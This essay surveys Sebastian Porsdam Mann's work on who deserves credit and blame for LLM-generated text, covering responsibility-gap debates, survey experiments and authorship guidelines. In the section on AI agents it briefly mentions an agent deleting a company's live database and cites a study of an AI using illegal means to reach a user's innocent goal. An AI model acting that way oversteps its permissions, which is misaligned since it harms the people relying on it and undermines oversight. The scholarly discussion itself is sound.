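# Sebastian Porsdam Mann on human responsibility for the outputs of generative AI

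## The debate on responsibility gaps that Porsdam Mann's work joins

Sebastian Porsdam Mann is a bioethicist and legal scholar who writes on the ethics of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studied philosophy, psychology and neuroscience and earned a doctorate in neuroethics at Cambridge, then held research posts at Harvard, Copenhagen and Oxford before joining a centre for bioscience innovation law in Copenhagen in 2024, according to the University of Copenhagen's *New postdoc at CeBIL* (2024). The InterAcademy Partnership's *Sebastian Porsdam Mann* lists him as an assistant professor at the centre and a visiting associate professor at the National University of Singapore. Since 2023 he has argued, nearly always with co-authors and most often with the ethicists Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu, that people are responsible for how they use machine-written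 text, and that they may deserve full blame for bad results but little credit for good ones.

His position can be divided into three claims. The first is that an LLM cannot itself be responsible for what it generates. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues wrote that LLMs cannot assess the quality of the information they use and cannot "currently" answer for a piece of work as an author must. They assert this more than they argue for it. Miller (2023) disagrees, contending in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* that if LLMs can make real scientific contributions, they can also bear responsibility for their errors.

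Another claim is that the person who uses the output is responsible for its faults. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023) compared this person to the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. The apprentice did not want a flood, but was reckless or at least negligent in starting something beyond his skill. The remaining claim is that credit depends on what the person contributed. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes the resulting contrast between credit and blame as an influential argument. The argument grew out of an older dispute about robots, self-driving cars and weapons, in which philosophers asked whether a machine can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, a case they call a responsibility gap.

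### Four things "responsible" can mean

Suppose an editor asks a chatbot for a page on edible mushrooms and prints it unread. The page describes a poisonous species as safe, and a reader falls ill. The chatbot's output and the editor's decision to print it are both causally responsible for the illness, since it would not have happened without both. The editor is also blameworthy, because a reasonable person would have checked. Accountability is the duty to explain how the page came about and to correct it. The editor would have that duty even if a competent botanist had read the page and missed the mistake. Legal liability concerns who must pay or suffer a penalty. A court may order the publishing company to compensate the reader, under some rules without finding anyone at fault.

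Philosophers in this debate mostly use "moral responsibility" to mean the relation to an outcome that makes it appropriate to blame a person for it, or to credit them if it is good. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher made similar distinctions between causing harm, deserving blame for it and bearing the penalty. He observed that these tend to go together when a human does the harm; they can separate when an autonomous machine is involved.

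### How a learning machine could leave nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, named the problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, which Danaher later called "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023). Matthias began with what makes it fair to blame someone. The person must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be free to choose among alternatives in light of them. Without this knowledge and freedom the person lacks control, and without control blame is unjust.

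Someone can be held responsible for what an ordinary machine does because the machine comes with an operating manual. The manual describes how the machine will behave in normal use, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. It can be implicit, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because people don't expect candles to explode. Having less control also means having less responsibility. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of twenty minutes, and it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss.

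Matthias then imagined a vehicle that learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to pick its route. It too falls into a hole, but this time the operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the bad choice was based on data the vehicle gathered after it landed. The same difficulty arises when an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its settings have changed since delivery, and the manufacturer could neither foresee nor prevent the delay.

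On this account, better engineering would not help much. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line and repair it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as facts or rules, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the system also keeps learning in use by trial and error, the tests go out of date, and the system cannot improve without making some errors. Both the maker and the operator therefore lose the knowledge and control that blame requires. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that we would have to find a way to deal with the gap in both morality and law.

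How far this applies to LLMs depends on whether a person can check the output, a possibility that Matthias dismissed in a footnote. He discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. The "trivial solution", he wrote, would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. But its designers intended the program for rural areas without such experts, and nobody needs it where an expert is available. That reasoning does not apply to a scholar who asks an LLM for a draft to save time. The scholar can still read the draft before sending it anywhere and take responsibility for it, and Porsdam Mann's position relies heavily on this. The position is weaker when users cannot judge the output. Matthias considered supervision impossible whenever a machine has an informational advantage over its operator, as an LLM may have over a layperson reading the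 fluent legal argument it wrote.

### The search for a culprit

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. Danaher separated them and thought much of the legal problem could be solved. People who sue for negligence usually have to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is difficult when a machine has learned its behaviour. But lawmakers can ensure that victims are paid by adopting strict liability, which removes the need to prove foreseeability, or by setting up a public insurance fund.

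Compensation does not satisfy the wish to see a wrongdoer punished, however, and Danaher argued that robots would open a "retribution gap", in which people look for a culprit to punish and find no proper one. He reasoned that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they tend to fit the penalty to the culprit's blameworthiness. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers will often be poor candidates too, because they neither intended the harm nor knowingly ran an unjustified risk of it, and because any remaining blame is spread thinly over large teams.

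Danaher granted that a strict believer in retribution could see nothing wrong with such a gap, since no guilty person is escaping punishment. He worried instead that people may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that fail to produce an offender. He had the same worry about a proposal to make company managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. After the Second World War, a tribunal convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of crimes that his soldiers had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly knew nothing of the crimes. Many people regard the verdict as unjust.

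A rule that the user always deserves blame would also make scapegoats of LLM users who had no fair chance of catching the fault. Danaher limited retributive blame to cases of intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and excluded mere negligence. By that standard, someone who reads a generated text a little too quickly and misses an error may owe an apology and a correction, and may deserve some blame, without deserving punishment.

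### Humans who direct the machine

Sven Nyholm doubted that the gaps were as common as this literature suggested. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017; in print 2018) rejected the inference that people are not responsible for what a machine does if they could not predict it. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomizing algorithm is plainly responsible for the damage, even though nobody can predict what the device will do. Nyholm argued that unpredictability could excuse people only if the machine were acting as an independent agent, and that self-driving cars and military robots are not independent agents.

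A self-driving car has a kind of agency. It pursues a destination, follows traffic rules, and is supervised by people who can stop it or take over. But it cannot discuss the reasons for its conduct, and its goals come from someone else. Nyholm compared it to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent said to, while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the parent started and controls their joint activity. The moral consequences are clearer when an adult initiates a bank robbery with a child. Even if the child holds the gun and does more of the robbing while the adult stands ready to give orders, we hold the adult responsible.

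On this view, the hard question is which human is responsible. Nyholm compared two accidents from 2016. After a fatal crash in a Tesla on autopilot, the company insisted that its customer was always in control. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. Nyholm argued that both stances can make sense, because the driver supervises the Tesla, while Google's engineers monitor and update its car. Nyholm proposed deciding such cases by asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. Nyholm accepted that there may be a real responsibility gap if people lose control of a machine altogether and can neither stop nor update it.

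This part of the older debate is the closest to Porsdam Mann's own view, and it allows that a careless user and a careless company can both be to blame for the same harm. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, a paper he co-wrote, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) hold AI companies morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm. They argue, much as Nyholm does in the Google case, that the companies keep some control over a chatbot after release and can monitor how people use it, even if they cannot control its outputs perfectly.

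### Good results that nobody achieved

Earlier contributors to the debate had asked who is to blame. In 2021 Danaher and Nyholm asked who deserves praise when a machine helps to produce something good. They began with Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the best human player was no longer at the top. They worried that something similar might happen in paid work. They used the term "achievement gap" for a good outcome that no worker can claim as an achievement, and described it as the inverse of the familiar gap about blame.

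To say when something counts as an achievement, they combined the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement with work on praise by Hannah Maslen, Savulescu and Carin Hunt. They arrived at four conditions:

- The outcome should have value, and the more it has, the greater the achievement. A neutral outcome, such as a Go title, can still count.
- The person must have played a significant part in bringing it about, and not by luck. A lottery winner bought the ticket but did not achieve the fortune.
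- The person should have committed something costly, such as effort, time or years of training.
- The person should have acted voluntarily.

These are matters of degree, and Danaher and Nyholm wanted an overall judgement rather than a checklist. Mozart may have composed with less effort than a lesser musician and achieved just as much, and someone who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still done something impressive.

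Automation threatens every condition except voluntariness. It can leave people with less valuable tasks, it reduces the effort needed to get the result, and it weakens the link between what the worker does and what comes out. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm is affected in all three ways. People who direct machines are less affected, but they are not exempt. Danaher and Nyholm denied that AlphaGo's designers, who built and supervised the program, were responsible in any meaningful sense for its particular winning moves.

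In Nyholm's earlier article, directing a machine is enough to make a person answerable for the harm it does, whereas in this one it may not be enough to make the machine's successes that person's achievement. Neither article puts it this way, but together they contain most of the contrast that Porsdam Mann and his co-authors later drew.

Critics have questioned how much the idea of an achievement gap adds. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, grants that automation may undermine achievement and make work less meaningful, but finds conceptual ambiguities in the claim that this creates a "gap" like the one about blame. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak version of the thesis, on which automation may make such gaps appear, from a stronger one. The two sorts of gap do seem to differ. A responsibility gap,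 as most writers define it, involves doubt about who, if anyone, is responsible, whereas in an achievement gap it may be clear to everyone that the machine did the skilled part and nobody earned the praise.

### From robots to text

Porsdam Mann wrote the 2023 paper on credit and blame with thirteen co-authors, including Danaher and Nyholm. They built on this debate without trying to settle it, reporting that many writers see a responsibility gap in the use of AI while others trace responsibility back to designers and controllers. The accepted manuscript cites neither Matthias's article nor Danaher's on retribution, but it addresses Matthias's problem in a broader form. It describes a negative responsibility gap, where it is unclear who, if anyone, deserves blame for generated content, and a positive one, where the same is true of credit. Like Danaher's article, it holds that people can be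 culpable for harm they never intended, though it sets a lower threshold, ordinary negligence. It cites Nyholm's article on the difficulty of assigning responsibility for what AI systems do, and follows the same line in holding that a person who chooses to use a generated text stays answerable for careless errors in it. It takes the idea of an achievement gap directly from the 2021 paper. Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought the lessons of the AI literature might not always apply to LLMs, so for questions of credit they also suggested drawing on debates about human enhancement, where philosophers ask how technological help affects the credit due for a performance in sport or elsewhere.

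Machines had been taking over skilled work since the Industrial Revolution, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that LLMs made the positive gap pressing because of the kind of work they do. Earlier automation had displaced people mainly in farming and manufacturing, and the common assumption was that creative and knowledge workers would be much less affected for some time. LLMs produce the things for which these people get recognition. A student can hand in an exam paper that took neither skill nor effort, and a professional who used to write reports may end up supervising the system that writes them. Most of the older cases began with an accident, such as a crashed car or a stranded executive, that raised the question of who was at fault. With generated text, the question of responsibility comes up whenever someone puts their name to good work, even if nothing has gone wrong.

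## Why users keep the blame and may lose the credit

In their 2023 paper on credit and blame, Porsdam Mann and colleagues start from two principles that are much older than LLMs. The first is that recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, which they note comes from traditional theories of blame and the legal standards that reflect them. The second is that a person deserves credit for a good outcome only if they exerted some effort, displayed some talent or made some sacrifice.

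An LLM can take the effort, talent and sacrifice out of writing, but it does not make carelessness acceptable. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a guide to filing taxes, glances at it and posts it online. They have done little to be proud of if the guide is good, but if it is wrong, they have still risked other people's money. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this contrast a credit–blame asymmetry. In the published version, they write that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" while the standards for blame stay the same.

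The argument holds LLM users to the same standard for credit as everyone else, so the metaphor of a raised bar is slightly off. LLM users more often fall short of that standard because the machine has done the part that used to show skill. They could still earn some credit through effort, talent or sacrifice, and checking the text is a form of effort. A user who compares every claim with a reliable source is not negligent, and deserves a little credit if the text turns out well. The asymmetry between blame and credit should therefore be smaller for careful users than for careless ones.

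Porsdam Mann and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in the paper's title, where they write that generative AI "entails" the asymmetry. In the text, they write that society "might be justified" in holding people accountable for deliberate or careless errors in generated text if they use the text in ways that harm others, and that we "might not think" people deserve credit for text that took little skill or effort. They also admit that it can be hard to say whether an output is good or bad, since many outputs help some people and hurt others.

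Porsdam Mann and his colleagues assign duties to developers and institutions as well as users. They want developers to warn people about inaccurate outputs, put disclaimers on text that may mislead, and moderate content better, and they want institutions to train the people who use LLMs at work. They recommend that users vet and label outputs before using them, and that nobody use them for important decisions yet. Their argument therefore gives a reason to blame careless users, but not to blame only them. If a newspaper tells its staff to publish forty generated articles a day, the editor who misses an error may be at fault, but the newspaper's managers have made proper checking impossible.

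### Blame for using an unchecked text

Matthias thought that blame requires knowledge and control, which people lose when a machine learns its own behaviour. The negligence principle suggests a reply, though Porsdam Mann and colleagues do not present it as one. Under that principle, users are blamed for deciding to use the text, not for how it was produced. The editor who printed the page on mushrooms could not have predicted which species the chatbot would get wrong, but it was enough to know that chatbots make such mistakes and that a mistake about mushrooms can poison someone. The editor also had full control over whether to print the page.

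This reply works well when the user has the time and ability to check. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, describe a user who knows little about a medical treatment, asks an LLM to explain it, and has limited means of telling whether the explanation is accurate or complete. They argue that users without expertise can still ask for primary sources and opposing arguments, but may struggle to tell whether these precautions have worked. When users lack the relevant knowledge, more of the burden should fall on the system's design, which should make its evidence easy to inspect. It would be harsh to call a worried patient negligent for believing a fluent answer. Someone who publishes medical advice they can't judge has a weaker excuse, because they could have chosen not to publish it.

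Users who take reasonable care will also miss some errors. An editor who had a botanist check the mushroom page would not have been negligent, even if the botanist overlooked the mistake. The paper says that negligence is enough for blame, but it gives no reason to blame someone who was not negligent. The blame can fall on the developer if the developer was careless, but if the developer took proper care too, nobody is to blame and a small version of Matthias's responsibility gap remains.

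How many errors are nobody's fault depends on how much checking we require of users, which the paper leaves open. If users had to verify every sentence, few such errors would remain, but users would lose much of the time an LLM saves them. Allowing spot checks would let more of these errors through.

### Agents that act before anyone can check

The harder case is an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as changing a database or sending messages. A person who drafts a letter with an LLM can read it before posting it, but an agent may send the letter before anyone sees it.

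Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, give three reasons why it is hard to identify who is responsible when AI agents cause harm. No one controls every step leading to the outcome, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing law assumes that humans make decisions one after another. Yet they reject the idea that an agent's autonomy explains the harm. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without instructions at each step, whereas philosophers in the tradition of Kant use the word for a being that can govern itself by principles it has endorsed. Only the second kind of autonomy would make an agent responsible. Medsker and Virmani point out that when an agent deletes a company's live database, some human defined its permissions, designed its training and authorized its use.

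This moves the question of negligence back again, from publishing a text to setting up the agent. It is easy to blame a manager who let an agent delete live data without asking for confirmation. It is harder when an agent with narrow permissions has passed sensible tests and sends one defamatory email among ten thousand harmless ones. Someone could have read all the emails, but then there would have been little point in using the agent. The 2023 recommendation to vet outputs before use would make anyone who runs an agent without reviewing its outputs negligent. That seems right for an agent that advises patients and too strict for one that sorts holiday photographs. Where it is too strict, no one will be to blame for some harms, and the practical question is how to compensate the victims.

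*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* comes closer to denying outright the claim that users keep the blame. It argues that users are not morally responsible for what a semi-autonomous avatar does on their behalf if it was trained only on generic data. They become responsible only if the avatar draws on their own data, values and goals, and if they had a real choice between systems. When an employer imposes a poorly personalized avatar, either the organization is to blame or no one is.

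The condition about choice is persuasive, since an employee who must use a bad tool has little control over the result. The condition about data is less persuasive, because a user who knows that a generic avatar may say things they would never say, and still sends it to negotiate a contract, has taken an obvious risk. Under the negligence principle, the lack of personalization gives the user more reason to be careful and does not excuse them.

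### Whether good prompting earns credit

The claim about credit depends on how much the user contributes. Some users rewrite their instructions many times, supply evidence and reject bad drafts. If this takes skill, they should get credit for it under the credit principle.

There is some evidence that making art with AI takes skill. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared professional artists with laypeople and found that artistic expertise carries over to work with an image generator. The public seems to doubt that skill is needed. The 432 participants in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), a study built around an art competition, thought that making AI art requires creativity and effort but not skill. They most often named the model's users as authors, along with the artists whose work was used to train it.

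Germani and Spitale say that treating skilled prompting as a kind of mastery is false and potentially harmful. They worry that people will spend their effort on clever wording instead of acquiring the knowledge to judge the answer. Their objection still leaves room for credit. A historian who gives an LLM the right documents and notices that it has misdated a treaty shows talent, even if the talent lies in history. But the historian cannot take credit for an elegant paragraph that the LLM wrote from a one-line request. Porsdam Mann has also moved in this direction. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares some uses of LLMs to the role of a senior author.

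### The few objections so far, and Danaher's defence of gaps

Direct critics of the asymmetry are hard to find, and most writers who discuss it take it as a starting point. *The Ethics of Generative AI* infers that, if the asymmetry holds, people who rely more heavily on AI risk more blame and can expect less praise. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes users as "losing on both sides" and argues that protecting them requires a clear standard of authorship, tied to a human who can defend and correct the work.

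Users may not suffer an injustice here. Those who publish a false tax guide deserve blame for not checking it, and they would not have earned credit for a good one that took them no effort. It would be unjust to deny users credit for real work merely because an LLM was involved, or to blame them for an error that no reasonable check would have caught. The loss of credit may also matter less overall than it first appears. Scripter rejects the strong claim that automation must reduce people's chances of achievement on balance.

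Danaher (2022) had already raised a different doubt in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it does something regrettable whichever patient gets it.

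Danaher described three ways of coping with a tragic choice. We can persuade ourselves that it was not tragic, which spares us distress but requires us to ignore the truth. We can accept responsibility and live with the regret, but then others may blame us too harshly for a choice that had no good option. Or we can delegate the decision, though another person must then bear the burden, as content moderators do when they view traumatic material so that others don't have to. A machine would not suffer in this way, so handing it the decision could reduce the suffering, but we would have to accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the choice.

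He claimed only that this is sometimes true, and granted that some systems make the burden worse. He also warned about what Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones", where the user of an automated system takes the blame for harm that the system's designers and owners had more power to prevent.

This leaves most of the asymmetry in place, since deciding whether to check a blogpost is not a moral dilemma. The two papers do differ on important decisions. The 2023 paper recommends keeping LLMs out of these for the time being, while the delegation Danaher defended would take place in settings such as hospitals and public services. His argument would relieve a doctor of the burden of a tragic choice, but it would not excuse a hospital that was negligent in choosing a bad system.

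### How 1,802 people judged Robin

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the public agrees with the asymmetry. They collected answers from 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023.

In a 3 × 2 design, each participant read one of six short stories about Robin, who skims a blogpost and publishes it. Robin had produced the post with a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, with a personalized LLM further trained on Robin's own earlier writing, or by hand with information from the internet. The post was full of either useful information that could help many people or disinformation that could harm many. Participants rated how much credit Robin deserved for the useful post, or how much blame for the harmful one, from 0 (none at all) to 100 (all of it).

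The table shows how the average ratings differed, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard LLM compared with no LLM | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* | no data |
| Credit: personalized LLM compared with standard LLM | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| Credit: personalized LLM compared with no LLM | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 | no data |
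| Blame: standard LLM compared with no LLM | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
| Blame: personalized LLM compared with no LLM | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 | no data |

In all three countries that had a comparison group, participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard LLM than for using none. Some explained that Robin had made little effort and others that Robin had shown little creativity, but we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Personalizing the LLM restored most of the lost credit in Britain and America, but less than half in China. Earp and colleagues conclude that Robin got about as much credit with a personalized LLM as with none, because the remaining differences were not significant. However, the ratings were still lower with the personalized LLM in all three countries.

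Blame did not fall significantly in any country. In Britain it rose by 11 to 13 points, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that people may have traced the bad output of a personalized LLM to faults in Robin's earlier writing, but this would not explain the similar rise for a standard LLM. Perhaps British participants thought it more careless to skim a machine's text than one's own. If so, they applied the same standard of blame to what they saw as worse conduct, which would fit the 2023 argument. Blame differed significantly between the two LLMs only in China, where it was 5.3 points higher with the personalized one. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes to technology and experience with LLMs.

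The experiment supports the asymmetry less directly than it may seem. In every group, participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. Earp and colleagues note that this is consistent with their theory, but that comparing ratings from separate credit and blame scales is questionable. The same difference appeared when Robin used no LLM, so AI cannot be its whole cause. The better evidence is that Robin received less credit with a standard LLM than with none, but no less blame. However, the researchers' two preregistered predictions were about personalized and standard LLMs, and the comparisons with no LLM were additional.

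A non-significant difference also does not prove that blame stayed the same. In the United States, blame was 5.5 points higher with a standard LLM, and the p-value was 0.128 after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, it would have been about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The American data are therefore compatible both with no change and with a smaller rise than the British one.

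The researchers excluded 192 of 640 people in Britain and 181 of 644 in the United States, mostly for failing a comprehension check. The remaining participants matched the population in age and gender but may have been unusually attentive. In Singapore, a programming error showed people in the no-LLM groups information about LLMs before they gave their ratings, so the researchers discarded those groups. Because Robin only skimmed the post in every story, the results do not show how people judge a user who checks carefully.

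### Later studies, and the limits of public opinion

*Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports two studies with 774 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw identical paintings, which the researchers described as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with one personalized to the artist. Personalization again increased the credit people gave the artist, and made them more willing to call the artist the author. It did not make them like the picture more or regard it as "true art". This extends the finding about credit to pictures, but the studies concerned achievement and art, so they provide no new evidence about blame.

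Writers themselves seem to react similarly. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people's sense of owning their writing fell by about 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale when they used AI, and adapting the AI to their style restored about 0.43 points. *Owning what one did not make* proposes that people who feel they had little influence over a work may also feel less obliged to answer for it, but adds that this would not excuse a publisher from checking. If so, LLM users may be least inclined to check texts they feel they had little influence over, though those texts most need checking.

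The options participants are given can also change whom they blame. Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, so participants could not assign a share of the blame to the LLM or its developer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system when they could. When the researchers removed that option, the blame often moved to the user, the victim or both. The researchers suggest holding those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full damages from any one of them.

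Such findings help to predict what juries, employers and readers will do. They may also explain why people hide their use of LLMs, a risk that Earp and colleagues mention. But they cannot settle who deserves blame. The mock victims behaved no worse when the AI was left off the list of parties to blame, and Robin was no more careless in the British version of the story than in the Chinese one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experiment about an AI that uses illegal means to reach a person's innocent goal, states that its approach is descriptive and does not prescribe how to judge such cases.

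People may also base their judgements on mistaken beliefs about the technology. One participant in the Robin experiment gave credit because the personalized post "was mainly composed of the author's own data". But personalization adjusts a model that has learned from a vast amount of other people's writing, so Robin may have contributed little of the useful information in the post. To decide what Robin deserves, we would need to know where that information came from, what Robin knew about the errors LLMs make, and how hard the information would have been to check.

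## Vouching for a text one did not write

Journals had rules about who answers for a paper long before LLMs could write one. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which reserves authorship for people who meet four conditions. In their 2023 paper on credit and blame, Porsdam Mann and colleagues considered whether an LLM could meet them:

- **Contribution** to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data. An LLM can arguably do this.
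- **Drafting** the manuscript or revising it critically. An LLM can arguably do this too.
- **Final approval** of the published version. A user can get an LLM to produce words of approval, but the condition exists to hold researchers accountable for their work, and an LLM's approval does not do that.
- **Accountability** for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity. LLMs cannot currently meet this condition.

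If a reader complained about a suspicious figure, an LLM could draft a reply, but nobody could hold it to a promise to investigate.

The ICMJE recommends that papers acknowledge people who meet only some of its conditions for authorship, without listing them as authors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed the same treatment for LLMs. They asked journals only to state whether they permitted LLM authors, in general or in particular cases. Several articles had already named ChatGPT as an author, while *Nature* and *Science* had forbidden the practice. In January 2026, the ICMJE added a section titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). In it, the ICMJE tells authors not to list AI as an author and makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything they generate with it.

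### Three criteria and a model statement

*Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models* (Porsdam Mann, Vazirani and colleagues, 2024) turned the position into rules for researchers. It set out three criteria and required a manuscript to meet all of them.

The criterion of human vetting and guaranteeing requires at least one author to take responsibility for the paper's accuracy. Whittaker, in *AI use in academia*, explains that this covers each substantive claim and the evidence for it. The authors must also have made a substantial contribution. The guidelines adapt this criterion from the ICMJE's first condition, but they also count designing the prompts or fine-tuning the model as contributions. Finally, the authors must acknowledge that they used an LLM.

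Discussing the reasoning in an interview with Sjøgren (2025), *Using artificial intelligence to write scientific articles can be ethical*, Porsdam Mann said that researchers should treat an LLM as they would a junior author and answer for everything it contributes. Scientists who run experiments will almost always have contributed enough, but a philosopher or literary critic could conceivably have an LLM write a whole article and contribute almost nothing. He saw no reason to demand a larger contribution from people who use LLMs than from anyone else. The guidelines likewise hold that LLM use should "neither lower nor raise" the existing standard of responsibility, as Times Higher Education's *Scholars share guidelines for 'ethical' use of AI in research* (2024) reported. Porsdam Mann also stressed that the criteria were the group's own proposals and had no institutional authority.

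Authors can show that they accept the criteria by including a model statement in their manuscript. In the statement, which Whittaker quotes, they declare that any use of generative AI follows ethical guidelines, that every author contributed substantially, that the work "has been thoroughly vetted for accuracy", and that each author "assumes responsibility for the integrity of their contributions".

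The statement is weaker than the criteria in two ways. First, authors who used no AI could truthfully sign it, so readers can't learn from the statement by itself whether an LLM was used, which one, or for what. It would therefore not meet the ICMJE's current rule that users name the tool and its purpose. Second, the vetting criterion requires someone to guarantee every claim, but under the statement each author answers only for their own contributions. If three authors each assume that another has checked the paragraphs the LLM wrote, all three could sign in good faith.

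### How much to disclose

In the 2023 paper, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had asked for much more disclosure. They wanted authors to state whether, how and why they had used an LLM, and to attach their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix. They did this themselves, since they had used ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document for the paper. They argued that people who vet a text need to know which texts call for extra care, and that readers need to know how much effort the humans made to give them the right amount of credit. Authors who used an LLM only to find a title or shorten a small passage did not have to disclose it.

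By the time of the interview with Sjøgren, Porsdam Mann thought that documenting every prompt and edit would be so cumbersome that researchers would use LLMs in secret. Under the lighter rule, authors must always acknowledge LLM use, but they only have to specify the model and how they used it if readers need this to reproduce, evaluate or understand the work. He was more concerned about the source of data than the source of ideas. Readers can judge an argument on its merits wherever it came from, but they would be badly wrong to treat an LLM's estimate of Norway's bear population as a count.

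The lighter rule helps readers vet a paper more than it helps them assign credit. A reader who learns that an LLM helped with a paper knows to check the references, but can't tell whether the authors spent a year or an afternoon on the argument. The appendix would have given some indication of that.

Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues previously supported mandatory disclosure of AI use. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), they argue that disclosure should be voluntary when researchers use AI to improve the grammar, style and readability of text they have already written. They do not extend this to sentences or paragraphs that the AI writes from scratch, which may repeat earlier authors' ideas without credit.

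Hosseini and colleagues consider three arguments for mandatory disclosure. The first is that it stops researchers from taking credit for a machine's work. They reply that writing tools are becoming part of the infrastructure, like word processors or the post office, which researchers rely on without acknowledging them. The second is that disclosure helps readers evaluate the paper. But readers would need to know which sentences the AI had changed, and most authors will write only that they used ChatGPT to improve readability. The third is that disclosure helps editors enforce their policies, but no journal bans using AI in this way, and editors cannot reliably detect it. Disclosure may also do harm, because reviewers may infer that the authors are not native English speakers and judge them less favourably. Hosseini and colleagues suggest a voluntary checkbox whose contents become visible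 only after publication.

The point about bias is the strongest of these, since disclosure would penalize the people whom the tools help most. The argument from enforcement would apply equally to paragraphs that an LLM wrote from scratch, which editors also cannot reliably detect, yet Hosseini and colleagues do not conclude that disclosing those should be voluntary. Even if editors cannot enforce a disclosure rule, it makes concealment a breach, which matters if the truth comes out later.

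The practical disagreement is also small. The 2023 paper already exempted minor rephrasing, and *Nature*'s policy exempts copy-editing by AI. In *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, the ICMJE likewise says that correcting grammar is generally acceptable and that content generation should be judged in context, though it still wants authors to disclose both. The hard cases are papers in which an LLM has rewritten every paragraph of a rough draft for style and perhaps changed some of the claims.

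### Smith, Jones and Charlie

The 2024 guidelines allow people to use LLMs in their writing but leave open whether someone who wrote none of the words can be an author. Hurshman and colleagues use the example of two imaginary professors to argue that such a person can.

Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some citations, and asks for a draft. She criticizes the draft, Charlie revises it, and she checks the argument and references again before adding her name as senior author. Professor Jones does exactly the same, except that her Charlie is an LLM. She submits the paper as its sole author and discloses what the LLM did. The argument has two premises:

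1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. If Smith counts as an author, so does Jones.

Smith meets all four ICMJE conditions, because reviewing a draft critically counts as much as writing it. Authorship depends on what a person contributed, and Jones contributed the same as Smith, so she is also an author. Hurshman and colleagues call Jones's role "minimal senior authorship". "Minimal" refers only to how little she wrote, and she may still have worked hard.

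Someone could reject the first premise by insisting that authors must write at least some of the text. Hurshman and colleagues respond that authorship in research is a technical notion that recognizes many kinds of work. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modelling had more than 15,000 co-authors, and a writing requirement would have excluded thousands of people who collected or interpreted its data. Hurshman and colleagues accept that fields such as law, where readers assume that every author wrote something, may need a different notion.

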